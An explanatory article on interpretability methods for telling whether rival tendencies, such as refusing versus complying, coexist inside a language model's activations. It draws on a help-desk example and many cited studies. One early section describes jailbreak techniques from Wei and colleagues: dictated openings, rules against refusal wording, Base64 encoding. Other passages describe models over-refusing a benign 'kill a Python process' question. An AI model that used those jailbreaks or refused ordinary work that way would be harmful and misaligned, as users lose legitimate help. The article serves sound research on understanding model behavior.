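# How Language Models Represent Competing Behavioral Pulls at the Same Time

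## What a competing pull is and how a conflict might be settled

Large language models are neural networks that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train them first to continue ordinary text, then to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. All of this training shapes one network, and a single prompt can activate tendencies that favor different replies. A *pull* is an internal tendency that, taken alone, would make one response more likely. When two pulls favor incompatible responses, the user sees only one of those responses. The pull toward the other may still have been active when the model produced its answer, or it may already have disappeared.

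Suppose a software company uses a model as its help desk. In the system prompt, which the model receives before the conversation begins, the company tells it to refer people to the manual and never give out commands. A user types, "How can I kill a Python process?" Programmers use "kill" to mean stopping a running program, and the user wants the one-line command for doing so. But the question resembles a violent request, and some models tend to refuse such requests because of their safety training. The model might therefore refer the user to the manual, give the command, or apologize and refuse.

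Models have actually made this mistaken apology. In *Think Before Refusal* (2025), a version of Meta's Llama-2-7B with standard fine-tuning answered this question by declining to help with "illegal or harmful activities". A version trained with a short reflection on each request explained the kill command instead. The habit comes largely from the later stages of training. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) asked Olmo-3-7B-Base, a model without the usual chat and safety training, the same question eight times and got no refusals, although adding a short cue could cause one.

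Developers publish rules for how such conflicts should be settled. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) sets out a "chain of command" under which a model should obey developers and users unless a request falls into a category that calls for refusal or a restricted, safe answer. By that rule, the apology is a mistake. The rule specifies the desired reply but not how a network arrives at it.

### The competing-objectives proposal

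The idea of competition in safety training goes back to *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). To explain jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse, the paper proposed two ways safety training fails. One is competing objectives. Developers train the same network to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, so an attacker can write a prompt in which refusing would conflict strongly with the first two aims.

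The simplest example asks the model to open its reply with "Absolutely! Here's". Instruction training favors complying with this harmless-looking request, and in ordinary text a refusal would be very unlikely to follow that opening. GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to 22% of 32 harmful requests when the prompt dictated an opening of this kind, and to 6% when the opening was only "Hello!". It answered 25% when the prompt included rules against common refusal wording, and none when those rules were reversed. The dictated opening alone never worked on Anthropic's Claude v1.3.

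The other failure they describe is mismatched generalization, in which a request arrives in a form that the model can read but that safety training probably never covered, such as the text encoding Base64. The model answers in both cases, so the two failures look the same from outside, but they should differ internally. With competing objectives, a pull toward refusal arises but is outweighed, while with mismatched generalization it may not arise at all. Wei and colleagues had no access to the internals of GPT-4 or Claude. They describe their evidence as "indirect confirmation" and leave the mechanism to later research. The concept of competing objectives is also incomplete, because an objective is a quantity that training optimizes, not part of the finished network. Two objectives might leave behind two separable pulls or a single blended disposition.

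### How a transformer arrives at a word

The models discussed here are transformers. A transformer processes text as *tokens*, which are words, word fragments or special characters, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of *layers*. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), for instance, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. The numbers that the network computes as it processes the text are its *activations*, and one run through all the layers is a *forward pass*.

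Each layer contains two blocks. The attention block consists of several *attention heads*. A head assigns a weight to each token in the text so far and copies information from the heavily weighted tokens to the current position. The other block, the *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron), transforms the information at each position separately. In the help-desk prompt, attention heads might bring "kill" and "Python" to the position of "process", where an MLP could then combine them into a representation of the phrase as being about software.

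Neither block overwrites the vector it reads. Each adds its output to it, and the running total at a token position is the *residual stream*. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the update at layer *l* in two steps, leaving out a rescaling operation for simplicity:

$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^{l} + \text{Attention}^{l}(x^{l})$$

$$x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}^{l}(x^{l,\text{mid}})$$

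The vector after the last layer is therefore the starting vector plus everything the blocks have added. A contribution from layer 5 remains in that sum at layer 32 unless a later block cancels it, so it makes sense to ask whether a losing pull survives.

To pick the next token, the model multiplies the final vector by a separate vector for each token in its vocabulary. The result is one score per token, the *logit*. A function called *softmax* turns the logits into probabilities, as *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) sets out. For a token *w* with logit *z*:

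$$P(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_{v} e^{z_v}}$$

The probabilities sum to one, so when one token's probability rises, the combined probability of the others falls. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last position has access to the whole prompt. The first word of the help desk's reply, whether "See", "Use" or "I" (as in "I'm sorry"), depends on the residual stream at that position.

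Researchers describe the contents of these vectors as *features*, properties of the text that the network encodes. A feature often corresponds to a *direction*, a line in the space of possible activations along which the property varies. (Networks can encode more features than they have dimensions because directions can overlap slightly.) Anthropic's researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures. When they set its activation to ten times the normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) treats that intervention as the important part of the finding. It draws on the view that a feature represents something only if it plays a causal role in the model's behavior, so activity that merely accompanies the bridge would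 not qualify. A pull by definition makes a response more likely, so identifying one requires a similar causal test.

### Encoding, pulling, registering, settling

If we stopped the help-desk model just before it wrote its first word and examined its activations, we might find any of four different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for another.

The model may *encode* both demands, meaning that its activations carry the information that the company forbids commands and that the user wants one. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from activations, can show this. But finding information in a layer does not explain how the model uses it, as Sawant and Krejčí (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied refusal by comparing activations at the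 last token of the user's instruction with activations at the last token of the whole prompt, a few formatting tokens later. Harmless requests that the model went on to refuse tended to group with other harmless requests at the earlier position, but grouped with other refused requests at the later one. If the Python question follows this pattern, the model can encode it as harmless and refuse it anyway.

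The model may also *form* both response tendencies. Evidence for this must show that one part of the activity pushes the response toward the command and another part pushes it toward the manual. The most direct test is to remove each part in turn and see whether the probabilities of the two replies move in opposite directions.

A model may also have a *conflict signal*, which is activity that indicates that two pulls disagree, separate from the activity for either pull. *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports a candidate from the Stroop task, in which a color word can appear in ink of another color. Besides features for ink color and for the written word, the experimenters found a group of features that was more active when one mismatched item followed another. Disabling this group raised the error rate on mismatched items from 2.5% to 20.8% and hardly affected items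 where word and ink agreed. However, these features have no clear interpretation and are active in many unrelated contexts, so they may have a more general function.

Language models often fail to mention a conflict while doing a task, even when they can identify it if asked. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five models pairs of opposed roles with equal authority, such as a risk-seeker and a risk-averse adviser. When asked directly whether the two roles were compatible, the models raised the conflict in 96% of responses. When they carried out ordinary tasks under the same instructions, half of the responses never mentioned it, and 45% followed only one role.

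Finally, the model *settles* on a reply. An *outcome signal* is activity that can be used to predict which pull will win. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports a strong one in Llama-3.1-8B. Using activations at the last prompt token, before the model had written anything, a probe predicted whether the system prompt or the user would prevail with 97% balanced accuracy. A classifier given only the type of conflict, its direction and the style of wording reached 80%, so the activations contain more information about the outcome than those surface facts do. But they may not contain two active pulls. The probe could reach the same 97% even if the losing pull had vanished several layers earlier.

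### Three accounts of the losing pull

The probabilities of the replies cannot show whether pulls are competing either. If the help-desk case has only two possible replies, the command and the apology, and the command's logit ends up 1 higher, softmax gives the command 73% and the apology 27%. That margin of 1 could come from a pull of 4 toward the command and a pull of 3 toward the apology, or from an unopposed pull of 1 toward the command. Only an intervention can distinguish the two cases. Deleting the pull toward the apology would raise the command to 98% in the first case and leave it at 73% in the second.

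Under *coexistence*, both pulls are active in the same forward pass, at a stated layer and token position. The losing pull is *outweighed*, meaning that it still contributes, but less than its rival. Under *winner-take-all*, only one pull remains active after the conflict is settled. This could happen through suppression, in which the losing pull forms and its rival then reduces it, or through early selection, in which the rival wins before the losing pull forms. With early selection, the network may still encode the losing demand, but no tendency to act on it appears.

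| Account | Losing pull across the layers | Effect of deleting the loser late | Effect of deleting the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence, loser outweighed | Active up to the output | The winner's margin grows | The loser takes over |
| Suppression | Active early, weak or absent later | Little or none | The loser recovers, if the deletion precedes the suppression |
| Early selection | Never active | None | The loser appears only if the deletion precedes the selection |

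These predictions assume that an experimenter can delete one pull without disturbing the other, which is hard to guarantee when directions overlap.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports something like each of the first two accounts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from 2024. The model does not recognize the name Michael Batkin, and when asked which sport he plays, it apologizes that it cannot find a record. Features related to sports were pushing it to name one, but a parallel set of "can't answer" features outweighed them. When the experimenters artificially activated features that normally mark a familiar name, the "can't answer" features weakened and the model named a sport, seemingly at random. This is roughly what should happen to an outweighed pull when the stronger pull weakens.

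When Michael Jordan replaced Batkin in the prompt, the "can't answer" features were inactive or weaker, and features for known people and known answers inhibited them. This fits winner-take-all better, at least for the inactive features. The "can't answer" features seem to be on by default, and the analysis does not establish whether they became active before they were inhibited, so the result does not distinguish suppression from early selection. Lindsey and colleagues traced these connections in a simplified stand-in for the model, then tested them by intervening on the model itself. The interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity to have interesting effects, so the researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

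Suppression can also be partial. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) measured how much an instruction not to use a certain word lowered that word's probability. Among cases where the probability was at least 0.80 without the instruction, it dropped by an average of 0.90 when the model complied and 0.19 when it failed. Some of this difference is expected because failures are defined as cases where the word appeared, which is more likely when its probability stays high. The drop in output probability is also consistent with the instruction either weakening the word's own pull or only pushing against it.

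One conflict may fit different accounts at different layers of the network. *HARC* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, the directions for harmfulness and refusal are closely aligned in the middle layers and diverge most in the late ones. A researcher who looked only at the middle layers could miss this divergence.

Token position matters as much. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a puzzle whose initials spell "bomb", together with a request for instructions on making one. The model assembled the word letter by letter without representing the request as a whole, and when it had written "BOMB" the features tied to harmful requests were still weak or absent. This was because the network had not yet combined "bomb" with the request for instructions, not because a rival had blocked the refusal through early selection. When the researchers activated a "make a bomb" feature at that token,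 the model could refuse at once. Without this intervention, it first wrote "To make a bomb", and only then did it have what the researchers call "two competing tendencies", to refuse and to finish the sentence. The probability of a refusal at that point was about 5%. The model finished the sentence and then declined to give details.

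## How pulls are read from activations and tested

To find out whether the help-desk model still had a pull toward apologizing when it gave the command, a researcher has to measure both pulls and then change each one. No single tool does all of this. Some tools only read activations, others alter them, and attribution estimates the effect of an alteration without making it.

### Difference in means and linear probes

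The simplest way to find a direction is the *difference in means*. The researcher records activations at one layer and token position for prompts that bring out a tendency and for prompts that do not, then subtracts one average from the other:

$$v = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$$

Projecting a new activation onto *v* estimates how strongly that prompt evokes the tendency. But *v* also reflects anything else that separates the two groups. For example, if the refused prompts are longer than the others, the "refusal direction" will partly measure length.

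The choice of groups matters even more with two pulls. Subtracting the average activation for prompts where the help desk apologized from the average for prompts where it gave the command gives a single axis from apology to command. A prompt with two strong pulls and a prompt with two weak ones can fall at the same point on that axis. Measuring the pulls separately takes two contrasts, one that varies the reason to refuse while holding the request for a command fixed, and one that does the reverse.

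Differences can also cancel when averaged. If half the prompt pairs differ by +*v* and half by −*v*, the mean difference is zero however large *v* is. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) studied 36 sets of questions about assistant behavior and personality in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Adding the mean difference to the activations changed behavior more reliably when the differences for individual pairs pointed in similar directions.

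A *linear probe* fits a direction to labeled examples instead. The usual form is logistic regression, which learns a weight vector *w* and an offset *b*:

$$P(y=1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

The label *y* determines what a probe can show. If *y* records which reply the model gave, the probe can predict it from the sign of the difference between the two pulls alone. Like the outcome signal in Llama-3.1-8B, such a probe shows only that the winning pull can be read from the activations.

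*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) warns that a probe placed just before a model mentions a candidate answer may be detecting the upcoming word rather than a decision. The paper recommends training a second probe for the upcoming word at the same position and checking that the answer can still be decoded after accounting for that word.

*Before the Choice* (2026) describes a stricter test for the option not taken. In its navigation-like task, the abandoned branch leads to two further states, one on the way to a reward and one at a dead end. A paired version swaps the roles of these states but keeps the labels and the chosen action the same, so a probe that reads only the choice cannot distinguish the two versions. The choice was easy to read in these experiments, with scores of 0.97 to 1.00, so a high score on the choice alone would have revealed little about the other branch.

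A probe can also succeed on a network that was never trained to represent the variables being probed. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, simulated networks that received a scrambled version of two hidden variables. A linear probe could recover the variables almost perfectly from an untrained network with random weights once it was about 100 units wide. The variables accounted for only about 20% of the variation in that network's activations, compared with 99% in a network trained to report them under strong regularization. Their further tests used vision models, but the mathematical argument applies to any sufficiently rich set of features.

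A failed probe is weak evidence too, because the property may be present in a form that no linear probe recovers well (*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, 2026). A drop in probe accuracy across layers therefore does not show that a losing pull has vanished.

Conflict prompts make this problem worse because a refusal probe trained on plainly harmful and plainly harmless requests has seen few examples that combine a reason to refuse with a strong reason to comply. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) simulated activations that held more features than dimensions, withheld certain combinations of features during training, and tested on those combinations. With up to 500 features, linear probes were about 83% accurate on the new combinations. A method that was given the true feature directions and searched for the active features in each example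 separately reached about 97%. The activations therefore contained the information, but the probes had relied partly on features that usually accompanied the one they were meant to detect.

### The logit lens

The *logit lens* needs no training. It takes the residual stream at an intermediate layer and reads it as if it were the last:

$$p^{l} = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(x^{l})\right)$$

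Here *W*<sub>U</sub> contains the output vector for every token in the vocabulary, and *norm* is the model's final rescaling step. In the help desk example, a researcher could track the scores of "Use" and "I" across layers at the last prompt position. If both scored well above unrelated words at layer 20, that layer would contain support for both replies.

Probabilities are a poor measure of this support, because "I" can lose probability just because "Use" gained some. Logits avoid that problem, but adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, as Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) note in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*. A logit is therefore meaningful only relative to other tokens' logits. Suppose an unrelated word has a logit of 0. If the command "Use" has a logit of 4 and the apology "I" has 3, the unrelated word gets about 1% of the probability. If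 they have logits of 1 and 0, it gets 21%, although "Use" leads "I" by the same margin. In practice no word is perfectly neutral, so this comparison suggests that both pulls are present but doesn't prove it.

The lens also assumes that intermediate layers store a concept along the same direction as the final layer. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reviews cases where this assumption does not hold. Readings are unreliable in early layers, and the method fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT. A *tuned lens* corrects for the mismatch by training a map from each layer to the model's final output. But on prompts with unstated intermediate steps, it tends to show the final answer instead of those steps, which could also make a conflict look settled several layers too early.

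A newer alternative, the *Jacobian lens*, multiplies the activation by a matrix describing how a small change at that layer affects the final layer on average, so its reading is closer to a measure of influence. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the lens's readings in Claude Sonnet 4.5 were most informative between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth. In later layers the readings become close to the model's output, so the lens could miss a losing pull that is still present in the activation.

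Two methods of reading the same activations can support opposite accounts. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) used yes-or-no questions to study models that do their intermediate reasoning in vectors instead of words. The model's output probabilities strongly favored one answer from early on, but probes detected support for both answers until a drop at the final step. The probes may have detected a pull that was still competing or information that no longer affected the answer, and only an intervention could distinguish the two.

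### Attribution

The logit lens gives a total for each token but does not show where it came from. Because the residual stream is a sum, the total can be split up. If *u*<sub>w</sub> is the output vector for token *w* and Δ*x*<sub>c</sub> is what component *c* added to the stream, then, leaving out the rescaling,

$$z_w = u_w \cdot x^{0} + \sum_{c} u_w \cdot \Delta x_c$$

Each term is one component's direct contribution to the logit, so the terms can show components opposing each other within a single forward pass. Zhang and colleagues describe an analysis of GPT-2 Small in which the model had to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Some attention heads promoted the correct name, while others, called "negative name mover" heads, suppressed it.

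Attribution can also trace a logit back to the words of the prompt. The quickest version multiplies each token's input vector by the gradient of the logit, which measures how the logit responds to a tiny change in that vector. *Integrated gradients* instead adds up gradients along a path from a baseline, such as an empty input, to the real one. For component *k* of the input *x* and baseline *x̃*:

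$$\text{IG}_k = (x_k - \tilde{x}_k)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial z_w}{\partial x_k}\Big(\tilde{x} + \alpha (x - \tilde{x})\Big)\,d\alpha$$

These contributions add up exactly to the difference between the logit for the real input and the logit for the baseline. For the help desk, the researcher should compute them separately for "Use" and "I". If the researcher instead attributes the difference between the two logits, a contribution of +2 could mean that a word raised the command's logit by 2 or lowered the apology's logit by 2. Separate results might show "kill" supporting the apology and "Python" supporting the command. That would link the replies to different parts of the prompt, but it would not establish that both pulls were active at one layer and position. Gradients also describe the effects of small changes, so their predictions can fail when the researcher removes a pull completely.

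### Activation patching

*Activation patching* directly tests whether an activation affects the model's answer. The experimenter runs the model on a source prompt and a destination prompt that differ in one respect, copies an activation from the first run into the second, and lets the second run continue. If the answer moves toward the source prompt's answer, the copied activation carried something that contributes to the difference between the two answers.

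Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, used patching to study code whose names or comments contradict what it does. They wrote 45 short Python snippets, each in three versions. In the first version, the wording and the code agreed. The second changed the wording, for example from "even" to "odd", and the third changed the code, for example from 0 to 1. The edits preserved the number of tokens, so every position in one version had a counterpart in the others. Four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had to predict each version's output.

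The models answered correctly 73% to 89% of the time when wording and code agreed, but only 33% to 64% of the time when the two conflicted. Many of the errors matched the misleading wording. The researchers kept only pairs that had produced such an error in at least one of the four models, so these rates do not estimate how often ordinary code misleads a model.

They then patched the residual stream at one layer and position at a time, in both directions. If *m* is the logit of the source's answer minus the logit of the destination's answer, the patch's effect is

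$$\text{recovery} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{destination}}}{m_{\text{source}} - m_{\text{destination}}}$$

A recovery of 0 means the patch left the margin unchanged, and 1 means it moved the margin to the source's value. Because dividing by a tiny gap between the two runs can make a trivial change look large, the main analysis included only pairs with a gap of at least 0.1 logits.

| Position patched | Typical layer of strongest effect | Median recovery |
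|---|---|---|
| The edited word or code | 2 | 1.01 |
| Intermediate "carrier" tokens | 10–11 | 0.52 |
| Last prompt token | 23–26 | 1.00 |

In one example, the wording was changed to "odd" while the code still tested for an even number. Patching first had a strong effect at the word "odd", then at the 0 in the code's test, and finally at the last token. Across 720 runs, the median number of carrier tokens was one. When the models wrote unit tests instead of predicting outputs, the same sequence appeared, with an extra stage at tokens the models had written.

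The method nearly guarantees the high values at the two ends. Patching the edited word in an early layer almost undoes the edit, and patching the last position in a late layer copies an answer that the model has nearly finished computing. The carrier tokens are more informative, although their median of 0.52 includes only tokens that passed a threshold of 0.3.

The experiment locates information that changes the outcome, but it does not show whether the pull from the wording and the pull from the code were active together. Each patch replaced the whole vector, so the recovery could come from strengthening one pull, weakening the other, or both. A narrower patch would change only the part of the vector along one pull's direction. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) uses this kind of patch to study questions about cause and effect. It replaces a single number, the activation's coordinate along one direction,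 with the value from the reversed question, and checks whether the yes-or-no answer flips.

### Steering

*Steering* changes activations without needing a second prompt. The experimenter adds a direction with some strength α:

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha v$$

Ismail, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *CBMAS*, varied α in small steps in GPT-2 Small, using directions for behaviors such as reassuring a worried user. The resulting curve has a *tipping point*, where the model's preference changes from one reply to the other. The tipping point measures the margin between two pulls, not the strength of either. If the pull toward the command is 4 and the pull toward the apology is 3, a push of just over 1 toward the apology reverses the outcome, and the same push is enough if the pulls are 1 and 0.

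Nor does successful steering show that a pull was present beforehand. The model that described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge had no such tendency until researchers amplified the feature. Removing a direction is a better test of whether a prompt evoked it. If *v̂* is the direction scaled to length 1, the experimenter subtracts the activation's component along it:

$$x' = x - (\hat{v} \cdot x)\,\hat{v}$$

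Removing the weaker apology pull should widen the command pull's lead, but overlap between their directions can make the result harder to interpret. If the two directions have a cosine of 0.3 and the activation reads 3 along the apology direction, removing the apology component also lowers the reading along the command direction by 0.9. The experimenter therefore has to take both readings after each intervention.

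Steering can also fail to separate rival tendencies. The *competing-target specificity* test checks whether a vector built for one tendency raises that tendency's score more than the rival's vector does. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) applied this test to ethical frameworks and found that the vectors did not qualify as distinct controls.

A direction that makes an accurate probe may also steer the model poorly. One possible reason is that the probe relies on features that don't affect the model's output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined this in a task involving truthful and deceptive answers, sorting features by whether they mattered to the probe, the output, or both. Changing features that mattered only to the probe altered its reading but not the model's behavior. Changing features that mattered to both consistently affected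 both, which makes these features better candidates for a pull.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe detects a property that a researcher has already chosen. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) looks for features without labels by learning to rebuild activations from a small number of active features:

$$a = \sigma(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = aW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|a\|_1$$

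Each entry of *a* is one feature's strength, and σ is a function that sets many entries to zero. The first term of the loss penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes feature activity. SAEs commonly have 16 to 128 times as many features as the activation has dimensions.

An SAE is useful for studying coexistence because it gives separate readings for many features at the same layer and position. But the activity penalty biases these readings toward a single winner. In the simplest case of one feature with true strength *s* and a direction of length 1, the best reading under this loss is *s* − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 1, a winning pull of 3 reads as 2.5 and a losing pull of 0.4 reads as 0. Some newer designs control sparsity differently, but those that keep only the strongest features can also discard a weak pull.

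Common features may also absorb rarer ones during training, as Zhang and colleagues warn, and SAEs never reconstruct activations perfectly. In simulations by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, SAEs did not consistently outperform probes on new combinations of concepts, mainly because they had learned the wrong feature directions. On eight text-classification tasks using real activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, SAE features gave 94.6% accuracy and ordinary probes 95.6%. None of these tasks withheld combinations of concepts, so they did not test how either method handles a new conflict.

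### Showing that both pulls are active

To show that pulls coexist, a researcher therefore has to read each one separately on the same prompt, at the same layer and token position, and intervene on each. Reading the command at layer 12 and the apology at layer 20 would not be enough, because one pull could have replaced the other between those layers.

Averaging can hide this even when the measurements line up. Suppose half the prompts produce pulls of (1, 0) and the other half (0, 1). The average is (0.5, 0.5), exactly what it would be if every prompt held both pulls at half strength. Plotting each pull's readings separately would distinguish these two cases, but not every pair of cases:

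| Pulls on individual prompts | Average | Both active on the same prompt | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) on every prompt | (0.5, 0.5) | Always | 0 |
| (1, 0) on half, (0, 1) on half | (0.5, 0.5) | Never | −0.25 |
| (1, 1) on half, (0, 0) on half | (0.5, 0.5) | On half of prompts | +0.25 |

In the last two cases, each pull on its own is 1 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest. The cases differ only in the joint distribution, which is how the two readings pair up across prompts. Covariance alone is also not enough, because prompts with pulls of (4, 3) and (3, 4) give a negative covariance even though both pulls are strong on every prompt.

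Neuroscientists face the same problem when an animal sees two objects at once, because a neuron's response averaged over many trials can look like a blend of its responses to each object even if it switches between them. *Neurons in Primate Visual Cortex Alternate between Responses to Multiple Stimuli* reports evidence of such switching from single trials in rhesus monkeys. *Multiple objects evoke fluctuating responses in several regions of the visual pathway* reports similar evidence from several brain areas. A language model given identical text computes essentially the same activations each time, so any switching in the model would occur between prompts, token positions or layers.

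Per-prompt readings also make the interventions more informative. Weakening the apology should have the largest effect on prompts where its reading was high and little effect where it was near zero. An average effect can hide exceptions. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) steered Qwen3-14B away from sycophancy and raised the preference for the intended answer by an average of 4.2 logits across 128 items, but on at least seven items the preference fell by 1.5 logits or more.

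### Controls

A probe needs a baseline that has no access to the model's activations. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares each probe with two such baselines. One always guesses the most common label, and the other is a classifier that uses only the prompt's words and simple properties such as its length. Only accuracy above the stronger baseline counts as evidence about the model's internal state.

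Surface features that affect a probe can be hard to spot. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examined probes meant to detect whether a model represents that it is being tested. The probes responded largely to the layout typical of benchmarks, even though the test and non-test prompts had matching lengths. Only probes trained on both kinds of prompt in both layouts were unaffected by layout. A study of refusal should likewise vary the wording independently of the pull.

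Another check is to shuffle the labels at random and retrain the probe. Accuracy should then fall to chance. If it stays high, the probe is fitting accidental patterns in the dataset or the procedure is leaking answers. Near-duplicate prompts often cause leaks, so *Causal Tongue-Tie* keeps each question and its reversed version together in either the training data or the test data.

For steering, the standard control is a random direction of equal length. If the random direction also changes the behavior, the effect is not specific to the chosen direction. This is a weak test because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular to the one under test, and vectors of equal length can disturb the model by very different amounts. Luo and colleagues therefore matched their directions by how much each changed the model's output on unrelated prompts.

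None of the researchers' 320 random directions had as large an effect as the anti-sycophancy direction. They also built 320 directions from the original data after randomly swapping the positive and negative labels within pairs. Four of these had a larger effect than the original, enough to fail the study's strict threshold. All four pointed largely the same way as the original, with cosines of 0.80 to 0.93, so shuffling had left much of the original direction intact. The failure therefore does not show that an unrelated direction would work as well.

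Finally, steered text must remain coherent. Strong steering can lower the refusal rate just because the model produces nonsense. Ismail and colleagues tracked how far steering shifted the whole distribution over next tokens and found the shift stayed small, but they did not test longer passages. A researcher who weakens the help desk's pull toward apologizing should check that the model can still write a usable command.

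## How one activation can carry several tendencies

Just before the help-desk model writes its first word, the information that determines that word has to pass through one vector at the last prompt token. If the pulls toward the command and the apology coexist there, that vector contains both. Vector arithmetic easily allows this, but the evidence that trained models do it is better for tasks and facts than for rival behaviors such as complying and refusing.

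### Storing more features than dimensions

If features are directions, an activation is the sum of the directions of all active features, each multiplied by its strength. A space with *d* dimensions can hold only *d* directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold far more that are nearly at right angles. *Feature superposition* means storing more features than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. This overlap causes *interference*, in which one active feature makes others appear slightly active too.

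Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks learn to do this. Each network had to compress a list of features *x* into a shorter vector *h* and then reconstruct the list:

$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat{x} = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

Each column of *W* is one feature's direction, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With five features and two dimensions, a network whose features were usually active stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When the features were equally important and each was active only 5% of the time, the network stored all five, with their directions forming a regular pentagon.

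Superposition works here because rarely active features are seldom active together, and a negative offset *b* followed by ReLU can remove small false readings. A conflict prompt is harder because it activates two features at once. In the simplest example, a network with one dimension can store two features as +1 and −1 on the same axis. This works as long as only one is active, but when both are equally active, they cancel and the vector is zero.

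The networks also tended to use perpendicular directions for features that appeared together and opposing directions for features that never did. A reply in the training data usually contains either the command or an apology, so a language model might store these two responses in partly opposing directions. This is speculation, and Elhage and colleagues considered it "very unclear" which of their findings would carry over to real networks.

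### Reading two pulls from one vector

Suppose that *u* is the direction for the command and *v* the direction for the apology, both of length 1, with a dot product of 0.2. If the pull toward the command is 3 and the pull toward the apology is 2, the activation is 3*u* + 2*v*, and projecting it onto each direction gives

$$u \cdot (3u + 2v) = 3 + 0.4 = 3.4, \qquad v \cdot (3u + 2v) = 0.6 + 2 = 2.6$$

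Both readings are too high because each includes a fifth of the other pull. If the apology pull is absent, the activation is 3*u*, but the reading along *v* is still 0.6. A researcher could mistake that 0.6 for a weak losing pull.

Someone who knows both directions can correct for the overlap. If *r*<sub>u</sub> and *r*<sub>v</sub> are the readings and *c* is the dot product, the true strength of the command pull is

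$$s_u = \frac{r_u - c\,r_v}{1 - c^2}$$

and swapping *u* and *v* gives the apology pull. Readings of 3.4 and 2.6 then give 3 and 2, while readings of 3 and 0.6 give 3 and 0. In a real model, other active features also overlap with *u* and *v*. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a dot product of around 0.016 in size, so a hundred unrelated features of strength 1 would typically shift a reading by about 0.16.

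The same difficulty arises in later layers. A component that responds to *v* only when the reading exceeds 0.7 would not respond to the false trace of 0.6. But if the command pull were 0.8 and the apology pull 0.5, the reading along *v* would be 0.66, and the component would not respond to that either. The apology pull would then be present in the activation but have no effect through that component.

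The correction fails completely when the directions are exact opposites, because the formula would require dividing by zero. If *v* = −*u*, then 3*u* + 2*v* is just *u*, so two strong pulls look like one weak pull toward the command.

| Pulls toward command and apology | Readings if *u*·*v* = 0.2 | Activation if *v* = −*u* |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 3.4 and 2.6 | *u* |
| 1 and 0 | 1 and 0.2 | *u* |
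| 10 and 9 | 11.8 and 11 | *u* |

A researcher might still find both pulls by looking earlier in the computation. If one attention head adds 3*u* and another subtracts 2*u*, their separate outputs show the opposing pulls even though the residual stream contains only the total.

### Revisions to the toy-model account

The 2022 work treated interference mainly as noise for the network to minimize or filter out. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found that it can also help. They trained similar small networks to record which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages of Wikipedia text. The reconstruction of word *i* has one part that comes from the word itself and another that comes from all the other words:

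$$\hat{f}_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\|w_i\|^2 f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j + b_i\Big)$$

If "December" and "Christmas" often appear together, the network can represent them with similar directions, so that the presence of "December" in the input strengthens its reconstruction of "Christmas". This produced clusters of related words and arranged the months in a circle. Researchers had already seen both patterns in language models. The effect was strongest when the networks had few dimensions or when training penalized large weights.

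Overlap between two directions can therefore reflect something the network has learned. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) similarly distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, which occurs between related concepts. In the help-desk example, the features for "kill" might overlap with the apology direction because requests containing that word often led to refusals in training. If a reading of 0.6 along *v* then made the apology more likely, it would be more than a measurement error.

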